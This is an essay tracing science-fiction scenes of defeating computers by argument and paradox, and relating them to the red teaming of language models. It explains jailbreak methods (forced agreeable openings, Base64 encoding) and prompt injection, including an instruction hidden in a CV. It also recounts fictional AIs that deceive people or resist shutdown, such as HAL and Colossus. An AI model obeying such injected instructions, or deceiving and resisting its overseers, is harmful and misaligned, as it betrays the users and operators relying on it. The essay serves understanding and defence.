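# Science fiction tropes of outwitting machines and their influence on AI red teaming

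## Language models, jailbreaks and red teams

In a familiar science fiction trope, a person defeats a computer by talking to it. The person poses a paradox the machine cannot resolve, argues it out of its purpose, or convinces it that it is wrong about who it is and whom it serves. These scenes create a cultural script, a shared expectation of how an encounter between a clever human and a machine will go.

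In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which gave a very large number of people a machine they could try to outwit as characters in science fiction do. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023), an interview study of people who attack language models, reports that screenshots of users talking a chatbot past its rules appeared within hours of each big company's release. Companies now pay for similar work, called red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses on behalf of those who want it to be safe. The attacks resemble the scenes in science fiction, but it is harder to establish whether the stories shaped the attacks or left attackers blind to weaknesses that no story contains. Both questions depend on how a language model processes a sentence.

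### Explicit rules and likely text

The computer in the stories is usually a program that executes explicit rules. Suppose a programmer writes one to decide whether sentences are true, with this rule for any sentence about another sentence: find the sentence it describes, work out whether that one is true, then apply the description. Fed "This sentence is false", the program finds the sentence described, which is the same sentence, and starts again. It carries on until it runs out of memory or a timer cuts it off. Another programmer might write a checker that keeps a list of accepted statements and stops with an error once the list holds both a statement and its negation. A contradiction really can halt either program, and one can point to the line of code responsible. (Neither would give off smoke, and a competent programmer would add a line to catch the case and move on.)

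A language model is a system that a developer has trained on large amounts of text. It produces its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The software splits the text so far into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers. Those numbers pass through a network whose behaviour depends on its parameters, which are values adjusted during training. Science News' *AI chatbots can be tricked into misbehaving. Can scientists stop it?*, a plain-language account of the chatbots of 2023, reports that the largest models already had 100 billion or more parameters. The network outputs a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The software picks one token, usually a likely one, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. It stops when it picks a token that marks the end of the answer or when it reaches a length limit.

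The probability of a complete reply is therefore a product, with one factor for each token t:

p(reply | prompt) = p(t₁ | prompt) × p(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × p(t₃ | prompt, t₁, t₂) × …

Nothing in this cycle checks that the text is consistent before going on, so a model has no mechanism for halting on a contradiction as the machines in the stories do. It processes a paradox with the same arithmetic as any other text. In human writing, the liar sentence tends to come with a paragraph about the liar paradox, so a model produces roughly that kind of paragraph. A reasoning model has learned to write out a long chain of working before it answers, so it runs the cycle many more times and may generate a lot of tokens on a puzzle, but the length limit still applies. Contradictions might well make a model's answers worse, but only experiments can settle whether they do.

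In the formula, each chosen token also helps determine the next. A reply that opens with a cheerful yes is likely to continue differently from one that opens with an apology, and some of the best-known attacks depend on this difference.

### Refusals and ways around them

After the first stage of training, a model only continues text. Matt Fredrikson, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Science News that a user at that point would get "plausible internet content", much of it inappropriate. Developers therefore train the model further on example conversations that show the behaviour they want. They also ask it awkward questions and adjust its parameters when it answers badly. Refusal training, the part of this process that teaches a model to decline certain requests, makes refusals more likely in the situations the training covered. It does not delete what the model has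 learned about poisons or fraud, as Sameer Singh of the University of California, Irvine, pointed out in the same article.

Developers and their customers also steer a model with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the software places before the user's messages. A shop's system prompt might tell its assistant to discuss only the shop's products. The model receives that rule as tokens in the same text as the user's messages. Developers train models to give the system prompt priority, but this priority is a learned tendency rather than a hard constraint.

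A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its training or instructions tell it to refuse. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) define it more exactly. The attacker submits an altered version of a prompt the model has learned to refuse, and succeeds if the model gives an on-topic answer to the original prompt. Their attacker could only type into the chat window and could not see the model's parameters or change the system prompt or earlier messages, which is roughly the position of the hero in the film.

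Prompt injection is a different problem from jailbreaking, although the two often overlap. It occurs when a model follows instructions in text that the system should have treated as data. In direct prompt injection, the user types the instructions. Early users of Microsoft's Bing Chat, for example, got at its private rules by telling it to disregard its earlier instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions arrive in a document, a web page or the output of a tool. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate who never interacts with the model hides a sentence in their CV telling it to approve the CV for interview. The instruction reaches the model when the recruiter has the CV scored as usual.

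Security engineers have met this kind of confusion before. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, gives the example of the telephone network, which once carried its control signals on the same line as people's voices, so a caller could operate the switch by whistling into the phone. In the 1980s a new standard moved the control signals to a separate channel, and the whistling stopped working. Databases had a similar flaw, called SQL injection, which let an attacker type a command into a web form and have the database run it. Programmers fixed this by adopting a way of writing queries that prevents the database engine from reading a customer's entry as a command.

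David C doubts that language models will get a repair of that sort, because a model doesn't distinguish instructions from data and only predicts the next token. He would rather treat the model as "inherently confusable" and restrict what the surrounding system allows it to do. His doubt about eliminating the problem is compatible with steady improvement. The second key update of the International AI Safety Report (2025) records that prompt-injection success rates fell over time as training methods got better, and that developers began layering several safeguards so that the failure of one would matter less.

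### Measuring compliance

The usual measure is the compliance rate, the share of trials in which a model does what someone asked. Researchers call this the attack success rate when the request is an attack. Deciding which responses count as compliance takes some care. Wei and colleagues classified every response as a refusal, an on-topic answer to the original request, or unclear. Unclear responses were those in which the model had misunderstood the altered prompt or strayed off topic. The researchers did not score the quality of on-topic answers, so confident but useless instructions counted as a success for the attacker.

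A success rate also depends on which requests are tested. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, which draws on interviews with 22 practitioners, argues that the dataset of attacks determines what an evaluation covers, and that most existing work focuses on benchmarks and success rates while paying little attention to how people assemble the datasets. NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* goes further and argues that red teaming should not quantify security at all. On this view, a single failure shows that the failure is possible, whereas a perfect score on a public benchmark shows very little, because a developer can train a model on the benchmark's prompts. This seems right for a developer deciding whether to release a model. It is less useful to someone testing whether a particular move works, because a move that succeeds once in a thousand attempts may be no more effective than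 a plain request.

### Why safety training fails

The most widely used explanation of jailbreaks also comes from Wei and colleagues, who proposed two failure types.

Competing objectives is a failure in which something else the model was trained to do conflicts with its safety training. Suppose a library has trained its chatbot never to reveal the ending of a detective novel. A reader asks who the murderer is and adds that the answer must open with an enthusiastic yes. The chatbot writes the yes because training has rewarded it for following harmless formatting instructions. In ordinary text a refusal rarely follows such an opening, so the most likely continuation is now the murderer's name. Wei and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the agreeable opening with a bare greeting, and GPT-4 stopped producing the harmful answers it had given with the original opening. The result fits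 the explanation well, because asking for a greeting is also a formatting instruction but doesn't make a refusal less likely.

In mismatched generalisation, the model can process a kind of input that its safety training did not cover. The same reader could put the question to the library's chatbot in Base64, a standard scheme for rewriting computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The model can read Base64 because its training data included plenty of it from the web. But the library's examples of questions to decline were all in plain English, so the chatbot never learned to refuse the question in Base64.

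The experiments used the leading models of spring 2023, chiefly GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. One set of test requests contained 32 prompts drawn from the two companies' own red-teaming work, which had also informed the models' safety training. The other contained 317 prompts that GPT-4 had generated and that both models refused when asked directly. Attacks built on the two failure types succeeded on more than 96 per cent of the prompts tested and on all 32 of the companies' own. These figures describe models that are no longer current. The paper also predicted that making models larger would not fix either failure, because larger models would still have competing objectives and might understand even more kinds of input that safety training had not covered.

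Researchers still use the distinction. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) applied it to models that handle images as well as text, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) sorts failures into the same two categories. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025), however, calls the distinction a "prominent hypothesis" and tries to refine it. It also holds that the reasons for particular failures remain poorly understood.

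Of the two types, competing objectives is closer to fiction. Arguing with a machine, or giving it a new part to play, tries to set one of its objectives against another, and Wei and colleagues classify the best-known role-play jailbreak under this type. Sending a question in an obscure encoding involves no argument and would be hard to dramatize.

### From war games to chatbots

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the "red" in "red team" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. The practice developed in the US during the Cold War, when the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the government in which the red team represented the Soviet Union. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, credit the US military with coining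 the term. They also mention a similar but much older role, the Catholic Church's devil's advocate, who argued against candidates for sainthood.

By 2003, the idea of a red team had broadened. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a review by a committee that advises the Pentagon, applied the term to any group that an organisation set up to challenge its own plans and assumptions. Such a group might play the enemy, act as devil's advocate or provide independent judgment, and breaking into computer systems was one of several things it might do.

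The board considered imagination particularly desirable in a red team member. It also listed ways red teams fail, including that a team playing a foreign adversary may miss the adversary's culture and produce a mirror image of its own side. The board was thinking of armies, but the worry also applies to people testing language models. If stories do narrow what people try on a model, a plausible reason is that someone asked to imagine beating a machine pictures the machines they have already seen beaten.

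Red teaming entered computer security in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency set up teams to test classified systems. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) describes how hackers went from suspects to consultants, with the US Senate inviting the group L0pht to testify in 1998 and large firms paying for reported flaws by the early 2010s. Microsoft established an AI red team in 2018 and had it look for offensive or false output as well as security holes. In 2022 Google DeepMind used one language model to generate attacks on another, and Anthropic recruited crowdworkers to provoke its chatbot into behaving badly. In August 2023 more than 2,000 volunteers attacked models from eight developers at DEF CON, a hacker conference in the United States. That October President Biden wrote red teaming into US policy through an executive order, which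 the government has since rescinded.

The term "red teaming" has become less precise. NVIDIA distinguishes security red teaming, which tests a model and its surrounding system against intrusions and leaks, from content red teaming, which tries to elicit unwanted output. Majumdar and colleagues complain that red teaming has narrowed from thinking critically about whole systems to finding flaws in single models. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) proposes treating AI red teaming as part of cybersecurity red teaming and using the same methods and tools. Inie and colleagues also apply the term to hobbyists who attack models out of curiosity and share what they find. A narrower sense that excludes hobbyists is more useful here, because they can test only what they enjoy, whereas a team working for a developer is supposed to test thoroughly.

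### Four claims

The suggestion that science fiction has shaped how people attack AI systems combines four claims. They need different evidence, and some could be true while others are false.

1. **The tropes exist.** Stories in which a human defeats a machine by talking to it are common enough, and alike enough, to count as a pattern. The stories themselves can settle this.
2. **Attackers use similar moves.** Records of what people type into chatbots can show a resemblance. They cannot show influence by themselves, since anyone facing a text box has only words to attack with and might well try arguing without ever having seen it done in a film.
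3. **The moves work.** This calls for compliance rates on identified models, comparing a request that uses the move with the same request put plainly.
4. **The tropes cause people to miss other weaknesses.** Someone would have to show that attackers overlook a class of weakness, and then that stories are the reason. There are duller candidates: conversation is the cheapest attack to mount, and a team that inherits a dataset of conversational attacks will go on measuring conversational attacks.

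## How characters in science fiction defeat machines

The tropes of outwitting machines covered here are the paradox trope, the persuasion trope and role inversion, which means changing who the machine thinks it is or who it thinks is addressing it. The scenes can be compared by the machine's fixed directive, what the human says, what the machine infers from it, and how the machine fails.

Characters in stories were outwitting powerful servants long before computers existed. In the *Thousand and One Nights*, a fisherman tells a murderous jinni that he can't believe something so large ever fit into such a small vessel, and the jinni climbs back in to prove it. Walter Scott, in his notes to *The Lay of the Last Minstrel* (1805), records a legend about the wizard Michael Scot, who had to keep a demon busy. The demon dammed the Tweed in one night and split a hill into three peaks in another.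 Michael finally outwitted it by ordering it to make ropes out of sea sand, a job that never ends.

### Paradoxes

Schlock Value's *Monkey Wrench* (2019), a review on a blog about old paperbacks, traces the computer version back to Isaac Asimov's "Liar!", published in the May 1941 issue of *Astounding Science-Fiction*. It was the earliest example the reviewer could find, but he had seen nobody confirm that it started the idea. The story's robot, Herbie, can read minds because of a manufacturing fault. Like every robot in the story, he must never injure a human being, and he counts disappointment and wounded pride as injuries because he can see them. So he tells people what they want to hear. He assures Susan Calvin, the company's robot psychologist, that a colleague loves her, and she then learns that the colleague is about to marry someone else.

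Calvin destroys the robot Herbie with a dilemma. Herbie knows what went wrong in his assembly. Two of Calvin's colleagues, Lanning and Bogert, want the answer, but getting it from a machine would hurt their pride, so Herbie hurts them whether he tells them or not. Calvin keeps repeating both halves of the dilemma as Herbie retreats to the wall, until he screams and collapses. She isn't trying to save anyone, and when Lanning accuses her of doing it on purpose, she replies that Herbie deserved it.

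Both halves of Calvin's dilemma are true in the story and don't contradict each other, but the law Herbie must follow forbids everything he could do. A few minutes earlier, Lanning and Bogert had asked him a question and wanted opposite answers, and he had avoided the problem by not replying. Calvin points out that silence also hurts people. In *I, Robot*, Asimov (1950) reworded the law so that a robot may not allow a human to come to harm "through inaction". That wording rules out silence, whereas in the magazine version Calvin has to rule it out by argument.

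Gordon R. Dickson's "The Monkey Wrench" (1951) comes closer to the popular idea of the trope. Cary Harmon, a lawyer, visits a weather station on Venus and bets the meteorologist, Burke McIntyre, that he can break its computer, the Brain. The Brain works on any problem until it has an answer, and it brings in idle banks of circuits when a problem is too big for one bank. Cary tells it that it must reject the statement he is making because "all the statements I make are incorrect". If the Brain accepts the statement, it has to reject it, but if it rejects the statement as incorrect, it has done what the statement said it must. The puzzle eventually occupies every bank, including the ones that keep the station habitable, so Cary wins his bet but both men are going to freeze.

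A security engineer would call this a denial-of-service attack, since it uses up capacity the machine needs for other work. It is closer to the ropes of sand than to "Liar!". The Brain also overlooks a simple way to resolve the paradox. If Cary has ever said one correct thing, his claim that all his statements are incorrect is just false. Schlock Value objects that anyone today would kill the process or restart the machine. The reviewer grants that the idea was probably clever in 1951 but thinks it has since become a joke.

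Much of the joke is about *Star Trek*, the 1966–1969 television series about Captain James Kirk and the crew of the starship *Enterprise*. Reactor's *Star Trek Re-Watch* (2010), part of an episode-by-episode review by Torie Atkinson and Eugene Myers, recounts the best-known paradox scene, in "I, Mudd" (1967). The 200,000 androids of one planet have captured the crew. They plan to serve humans so well that humans come to depend on them and can be controlled. The androids coordinate through a single android called Norman.

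The crew first confuse the lesser androids with nonsense, such as dancing to music that nobody is playing. Spock, the ship's logical first officer, tells one android that he loves her, then tells her duplicate that he hates her because the two are identical. The androids seize up. In front of Norman, the crew then pretend to shoot a colleague and set off an invisible bomb. When Norman objects that there was no explosion, Harry Mudd, a swindler now helping the crew, says that he lied. Kirk adds that everything Mudd says is a lie, and Mudd says, "I am lying." Norman reasons that if this is a lie, Mudd is telling the truth, which he can't be if everything he says is a lie. Norman asks for an explanation, smoke comes out of his head, and he shuts down.

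Mudd's last sentence is the liar paradox, and unlike Cary's, it has no consistent answer. But Norman could have declined to look for one. He never considers that Kirk might be wrong about Mudd, or that people who have just lied to him about a bomb may be trying to trick him. The scene depends on a machine that can reason about lies but can't suspect a trick.

### Arguments

More often Kirk wins by argument. In "The Return of the Archons" (1967), a computer called Landru has kept the people of a planet docile for thousands of years. Its directive is the good of "the Body", the whole society. In the exchange that Reactor's *The Return of the Archons* quotes, Landru says the Body lives but Landru reserves creativity for itself. Spock answers that the Body needs creativity to be healthy, so it is dying. Kirk tells Landru that it is the evil it was supposed to remove, and Landru destroys itself.

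In "The Ultimate Computer" (1968), a computer called the M-5 runs the *Enterprise* for a trial. It mistakes a war game for a real attack and kills hundreds of people on other ships. *Star Trek Re-Watch* (Atkinson and Myers, 2010) reproduces the argument that stops it. The M-5 says it must survive to protect humans by doing dangerous work in their place. Kirk asks whether it must survive by murder, and it replies that it cannot murder, because murder is contrary to the laws of man and God. Kirk then persuades it that it has already murdered a ship's crew and that the penalty is death. The M-5 shuts down, leaving the *Enterprise* defenceless in front of the surviving ships.

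The two arguments have the same form:

1. Whatever is F must be destroyed.
2. You are F.
3. Therefore you must be destroyed.

In Star Trek, Kirk defeats Landru and the M-5 with a valid argument: anything with a certain property must be destroyed, the machine has that property, and so the machine must be destroyed. For Landru, the property is being "harmful to the Body", and for the M-5 it is being "guilty of murder". Each machine already accepts the first premise, or something close to it, so Kirk only has to establish the second. The machine then acts on the conclusion because it makes no exception for itself. A paradox, by contrast, leads to no conclusion that a machine could act on.

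The strength of the argument depends on its second line. *Episode Review of Star Trek* (2008), a review on a University of Maryland astronomy site, notes that Kirk gets the M-5 to scan the dead ship, so the M-5 can check that line. Landru has only its visitors' word that a society without creativity must die, and the society it runs has lasted for thousands of years, which is fairly good evidence that they are wrong.

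Before Kirk reasons with the M-5, its inventor, Richard Daystrom, tells it that killing is wrong and that it should protect human life. He gets nowhere and breaks down into a rant about his career. Kirk instead asks questions, so that the M-5 states the premises itself. He is also gambling that the machine might have something like a conscience, because Daystrom modelled it on his own mind. In remarks added in 2025, *Episode Review of Star Trek* compares this inheritance to the way generative AI takes on the errors and biases of its training data. In that one respect, the M-5 resembles a language model more than Norman or the Brain does.

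In *WarGames* (1983), a film that later influenced US computer security policy, the hero defeats the machine with a demonstration instead of an argument. David Lightman, a teenager, breaks into a military computer called Joshua and starts what he believes is a game about nuclear war. Joshua keeps trying to win, which would mean launching real missiles. Lightman gets it to play noughts and crosses against itself, and game after game ends in a draw. Joshua then runs its war simulations, finds no winner in any of them, and gives up the launch.

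Nobody tells Joshua what to conclude. It still prefers to win, but it no longer believes this particular game can have a winner. That makes the scene much more believable than Landru's suicide, though it depends on a machine that can learn from its own play and act on the lesson within minutes.

### Mistaken identities

"The Changeling" (1967) adds a mistaken identity to Kirk's usual argument. Jackson Roykirk built the space probe Nomad to look for new life. After a meteor damaged it, Nomad merged with an alien probe built to sterilise soil samples. The combined machine looks for life and sterilises whatever is imperfect, and it has wiped out a population of four billion. It spares the *Enterprise* because its damaged memory leads it to mistake Kirk for Roykirk. It also obeys Kirk, until he loses his temper and tells it that he is a "biological unit" like the ones it has been killing.

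Having lost his authority, Kirk uses the same mistake in another way. Reactor's *The Changeling* quotes the dialogue, in which he first gets Nomad to agree that everything in error must be sterilised, without exception. He then says that he made an error in creating Nomad, but Nomad considers itself perfect and answers that his data is faulty. So he tells it that Roykirk is dead and that it has made three errors by mistaking Kirk for him, not discovering the mistake, and not sterilising itself for it. When Kirk orders it to carry out its prime function, Nomad can only repeat the word "error", and the crew beam it into space just before it blows up.

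The argument has the same three lines as before, with "in error" as F. During the scene, Nomad goes from judging imperfect things to being one of them, while its rule stays the same.

Reviewers have questioned why Nomad accepts Kirk's argument. DeCandido (2015), in *Star Trek The Original Series Rewatch*, asks why Nomad would believe Kirk when he says he isn't the creator, since it had already stopped taking his orders. Atkinson asks why it doesn't assume that Kirk is imperfect and therefore wrong, which is more or less the answer it gave him a moment earlier. A review of the episode on the Maryland site, also titled *Episode Review of Star Trek*, suggests that Nomad doesn't know humans can lie. Kirk is telling the truth about Roykirk, but Nomad has no way to be sure of that. According to Reactor, in an early draft Kirk instead fed the probe all the literature in the ship's computer, and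 it destroyed itself from the "flood of illogic".

Joshua makes a similar mistake in *WarGames*. Lightman gets in with a password that the machine's designer, Stephen Falken, left for his own use, and Joshua greets him as Professor Falken from then on. *Computer recalcitrance on Star Trek* describes an earlier, more careful computer in "Assignment: Earth" (1968), which makes a man prove his identity by more than his voice before it will obey him. The check annoys both of them, but a similar one would have prevented the mistake in "The Changeling".

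### Stories in which talking fails

Some writers doubted the device early on, including the two who had used it first. In Asimov's "Little Lost Robot", which follows "Liar!" in *I, Robot*, engineers work in weak radiation that is safe for half an hour, but their robots keep rushing in to drag them out. When the engineers argue that there is no danger, the robots answer that a man might forget and stay for an hour. Direct orders also fail, because the rule against letting humans come to harm, part of the First Law, outranks the law of obedience. The engineers can't persuade the robots, so the manufacturer eventually supplies ones without that rule.

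Dickson returned to the subject in "Computers Don't Argue" (1965), a story told entirely in letters. A man tries to correct a book club's automated bill for a damaged book, and a chain of machines and clerks turns the dispute into a criminal case and finally a death sentence. These computers are as literal as the Brain, but here their literalness makes them impossible to argue with, because they can't process anything the man writes.

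In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), a computer controls the American nuclear arsenal and its makers try to regain control. Colossus links up with its Soviet counterpart and takes charge of both countries. When programmers try to overload it, it recognises the attempt and has them shot. Its designer deceives it for a while by persuading it that he needs unwatched evenings with a mistress, who is really a colleague carrying messages. Their plan to disarm the missiles secretly also fails, because Colossus has been watching. The computer is still in power when the film ends.

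In the comedy *Dark Star* (1974), an astronaut persuades an intelligent bomb not to explode, but only temporarily. The bomb is stuck to the ship and insists on detonating on schedule. The astronaut asks how it knows that its senses are reliable, and it admits that the order to detonate might be false data. It returns to its bay to think and concludes that it can be sure only of itself. Since the astronaut's reason for doubting the first order applies to every other order too, the bomb dismisses the crew and their new orders as false data, and explodes.

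By 2011 the paradox was familiar enough for a video game to make fun of it. In *Portal 2*, the computer GLaDOS tries to destroy a rival, Wheatley, by saying "this sentence is false", while telling herself not to think about it. Wheatley, who is too dim to see the problem, says he'll go with "true" and adds that he may have heard that one before. Some simpler machines nearby do break down. In the game, the trick works on any machine that takes the sentence seriously, including GLaDOS.

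### Conflicts that nobody planned

A machine's directives can also conflict without an opponent causing it. In Asimov's *Runaround* (1942), two men on Mercury send a robot to fetch selenium from a pool. The Second Law (obedience) drives it towards the pool, but the Third Law (self-preservation), which its makers have strengthened in this model, drives it away from the danger there. The robot circles the pool at the distance where the two laws balance. The men recover it when one of them puts himself in danger, because the First Law, which forbids letting humans come to harm, overrides the other two.

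HAL 9000, the computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), is the best-known machine of this kind. HAL falsely reports a fault, and when the two astronauts who are awake consider disconnecting it, it starts killing the crew. The film leaves HAL's breakdown largely unexplained. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same year, HAL breaks down because its designers built it to handle information without distorting it, and its superiors then ordered it to hide the purpose of the mission from those two astronauts.

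HAL fails without being attacked and, unlike Norman, keeps talking calmly as it becomes dangerous. The astronaut David Bowman stops it by removing its memory units by hand. HAL, rather than the human, tries persuasion, telling Bowman that it feels much better now and later that it is afraid, but he keeps removing the units.

### Why the device appealed

Critics usually explain these scenes by contrasting human feeling with machine logic. The m0vie blog (2013) calls the plot archetypal for *Star Trek*, traces it to the earlier episode "What Are Little Girls Made Of?", and says that Kirk uses his humanity to talk the machines into destroying themselves. *Star Trek (1966-69)*, an essay on a University of Southern California site, places Kirk in a "humanist critique" of computing that was common in the period. It says that Kirk is happy to use technology unless human priorities come second to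 a machine's. In its reading, the M-5 is defeated because it lacks a sense of context and interprets its programming too literally, and Kirk's intuition saves the day. The essay finds the same opposition in the running quarrel between Spock and the emotional Dr. McCoy, and considers it too sharp to allow much serious thought about computers.

The contrast fits "I, Mudd", where the crew relies mainly on silliness, but it doesn't fit the other scenes very well. Kirk beats Nomad with what Spock calls a "dazzling display of logic". He beats the M-5, a machine with a human mind's flaws, in the same way, which surprised Myers. Where Kirk has an advantage, it seems to come more from knowing that people bluff than from feeling. Norman and Nomad can follow an argument, but neither asks what the person making it wants.

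The fear of losing work to machines was another part of the appeal. The mathematician Laurence Wolfe wrote the story behind "The Ultimate Computer". According to Atkinson and Myers, the scriptwriter, D.C. Fontana, added Kirk's fear that a machine would replace him to comment on the jobs people were losing to mechanisation in the late 1960s. During the computer's test run, another officer calls Kirk "Captain Dunsel", after a cadets' word for a part that serves no purpose. Viewers who shared Kirk's fear could then watch him out-argue the computer.

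Writers may also rely on conversation because it is cheap to film and is one of the few options left to a hero whose opponent is too strong to fight. Nomad absorbs a torpedo, and the M-5 kills a man who tries to unplug it and fools the engineers who try to cut it off.

The device was rarer than its reputation suggests. Schlock Value counts seven cases in the original *Star Trek*, about 9 per cent of the episodes with Kirk in them, and criticises the fan encyclopedia TV Tropes for a list of "logic bombs" in which many entries are ordinary paradoxes with no computer involved. Seven is still a lot for one series. *Episode Review of Star Trek* otherwise admires "The Ultimate Computer" but counts the repeated ending as a weakness. Audiences do recognise a pattern, then, but its most famous form, the paradox, appears in only one of the four Kirk victories described here.

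At least one viewer also connected Kirk's trick with a real machine well before ChatGPT. Rowland (2012), in *Kirk Your Enthusiasm (5)*, begins an essay on the Nomad scene by joking that he has convinced Siri, Apple's voice assistant, that it is an ambitious junior officer in the Gestapo. He then presents Kirk as the pioneer of befuddling machines and as proof that the human spirit cannot be reduced to binaries. Rowland doesn't say that *Star Trek* gave him the idea, so the essay shows only that by 2012 someone joking about tricking a voice assistant could think of Kirk.

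### What the scenes assume

The successful scenes rely on a handful of assumptions about machines and attacks:

1. **The machine is literal and consistent.** It takes a sentence at face value, applies its rule wherever the rule leads, and treats a contradiction as something it has to resolve. A reader commenting on Reactor's review of "The Return of the Archons" marvelled at how readily these computers accept unfiltered data from anyone, and joked that Kirk's name works like an SQL injection.
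2. **The machine has one mind.** There is a single reasoner to convince, and whatever it concludes, the whole system does. When Norman fails, so do his 200,000 androids. No second program reviews Landru's decision to destroy itself, and no human operator has to approve it.
3. **The attack comes through conversation.** The attacker speaks to the machine openly and in ordinary language, and the machine knows who is speaking even when it is wrong about who that person is. *WarGames* is a partial exception. Lightman finds Joshua by having his own computer dial telephone numbers one after another, and gets in with a password he has worked out from research on its designer. Only the ending depends on what he says to it.
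4. **One decisive stroke is enough.** The hero may need a few sentences to reach the fatal one, but he gets it right on the first serious attempt. He doesn't try a hundred wordings, and he doesn't need the trick to work on another machine the next day.
5. **The failure is visible and final.** Herbie screams, Norman smokes and Nomad explodes. Joshua survives, but it announces what it has learned in front of a room full of officers. HAL is the exception, and the astronauts have trouble telling that anything is wrong with it. In the other scenes nobody has to check whether the attack succeeded, or whether the machine has merely said that it did.

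## Paradox and what contradictions do to a language model

The paradox trope exaggerates two real facts: a contradiction ruins a system of classical logic, and a computer program can run forever.

Logicians call the ruin the principle of explosion, because a contradiction implies every sentence whatsoever. The proof is short. Suppose a ship's computer has accepted both that the airlock is open and that the airlock is not open. It can then reason like this:

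1. The airlock is open.
2. So the airlock is open or the moon is made of cheese. (An "or" statement is true as long as one half of it is.)
3. The airlock is not open.
4. So the moon is made of cheese.

Any sentence could replace the one about the moon, including "this ship must be destroyed". But the principle only permits a reasoner to draw these conclusions; it doesn't require it to. A program that did draw them all would keep running, though nobody could rely on it, since it would eventually prove every sentence and its negation.

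The endless loop is closer to what happens to Norman and the Brain, and at least one real machine behaved that way. In 1947 two Harvard undergraduates, William Burkhart and Theodore Kalin, spent $150 building a machine to do their logic homework. Futility Closet's *Working Smarter* (2019) quotes the writer Martin Gardner, who reported that certain paradoxes made the machine switch rapidly back and forth between true and false. Kalin said that one of them made "a hell of a racket" and thought it might be a version of Russell's paradox, about the set of all sets that don't contain themselves.

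### Why a language model answers anyway

Since a language model handles a paradox with the same arithmetic as any other text, the cost of an answer depends on length. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, approximate the provider's cost for one request as

C ≈ κ × (L_in + L_reason + L_out)

where the three lengths are the numbers of tokens in the prompt, in the model's written reasoning and in its final answer, and κ is the cost per token. (For very long texts the true cost climbs faster than this, because the network relates each new token to all the earlier ones.) A paradox can make a request expensive only by getting the model to write more, and the provider can limit how much it writes.

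Explosion isn't much of a threat either, because a model learns from human writing, and people who contradict themselves don't usually go on to assert everything else. Learning from human writing also makes it easy for a model to describe the liar paradox.

Telling a paradox from other statements is harder. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) gave Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, 85 statements built from 17 philosophical cases. The model had to label each one coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined, and explain its choice in a sentence. It recognised 31 of the 32 paradoxes, but it also applied the paradox label to half of the 24 plain contradictions and 8 of the 17 coherent control statements. It called 58 of the 85 statements paradoxes and got 47 labels right. The model made many labelling errors, but it did not shut down as androids in science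 fiction do when given a paradox.

Some of Lee's labels are debatable. For example, the ship whose planks have all been replaced is a puzzle about identity rather than an impossibility. A cleaner test needs statements whose status anyone can check by counting.

### No solution, two solutions, one solution

The relevant number is how many consistent assignments a system of statements has. An assignment marks every statement in the system as true or false. It is consistent if each statement marked true describes the marks correctly and each statement marked false describes them incorrectly.

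"This sentence is false" cannot be either true or false without contradiction. If it is true, then it must be false, because that is what it says, and if it is false, then what it says is correct, so it must be true.

"This sentence is true" can be either true or false without contradiction. Its description of itself is right if the sentence is true and wrong if it is false, as a false sentence's description should be. Nothing favours one value over the other.

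Bae (2026), in *Phantom Paradoxes*, adds a system that looks just as tangled but has exactly one. Three speakers each make a statement:

- A says that B's statement is true.
- B says that C's statement is false.
- C says that A's statement is false and B's is true.

Three statements have eight possible assignments, so it is easy to check them all. Each row below shows a guess and the three values that would follow if it were right.

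| Guess for A, B, C | A should match B | B should be the opposite of C | C should be true only if A is false and B is true | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true, true, true | true | false | false | no |
| **true, true, false** | **true** | **true** | **false** | **yes** |
| true, false, true | false | false | false | no |
| true, false, false | false | true | false | no |
| false, true, true | true | false | true | no |
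| false, true, false | true | true | true | no |
| false, false, true | false | false | false | no |
| false, false, false | false | true | false | no |

Only the second row reproduces its own guess, so A and B are telling the truth and C is not. A shortcut is to notice that A's statement must have the same truth value as B's, so C is wrong to claim that they differ. That makes B's statement true, and therefore A's as well.

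Following the references one at a time never gives any statement a value. Bae calls this method propagation and takes its formal version from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Every statement starts as "unknown", and each round fills in any value that follows from values already known. This would work if C had said that two and two make five. C's statement would be marked false in the first round, B's true in the second, and A's true in the third. In the original system, A's value can be filled in only after B's, B's only after C's, and C's only after A's or B's, so no round ever fills in a value.

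Guessing and correcting doesn't help much. If the corrected values from the last row of the table, where all three statements are false, become the next guess, they lead to false, true, false, then to true, true, true, then to true, false, false, and then back to false, true, false. All seven wrong guesses end up in this loop of three. A machine that worked this way would oscillate much as Burkhart and Kalin's did, even though the puzzle has an answer. A procedure like this can therefore fail to settle even when the statements are consistent.

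### Finding contradictions that are not there

Bae tested whether language models make that mistake, reporting a contradiction when a circular system merely fails to settle. He calls the error a phantom paradox. The test used systems of four to six statements, and the main comparison covered 56 circular ones that each had exactly one consistent assignment. The prompt defined "inconsistent" as meaning that no assignment satisfied every condition, so "inconsistent" was the wrong answer for all 56.

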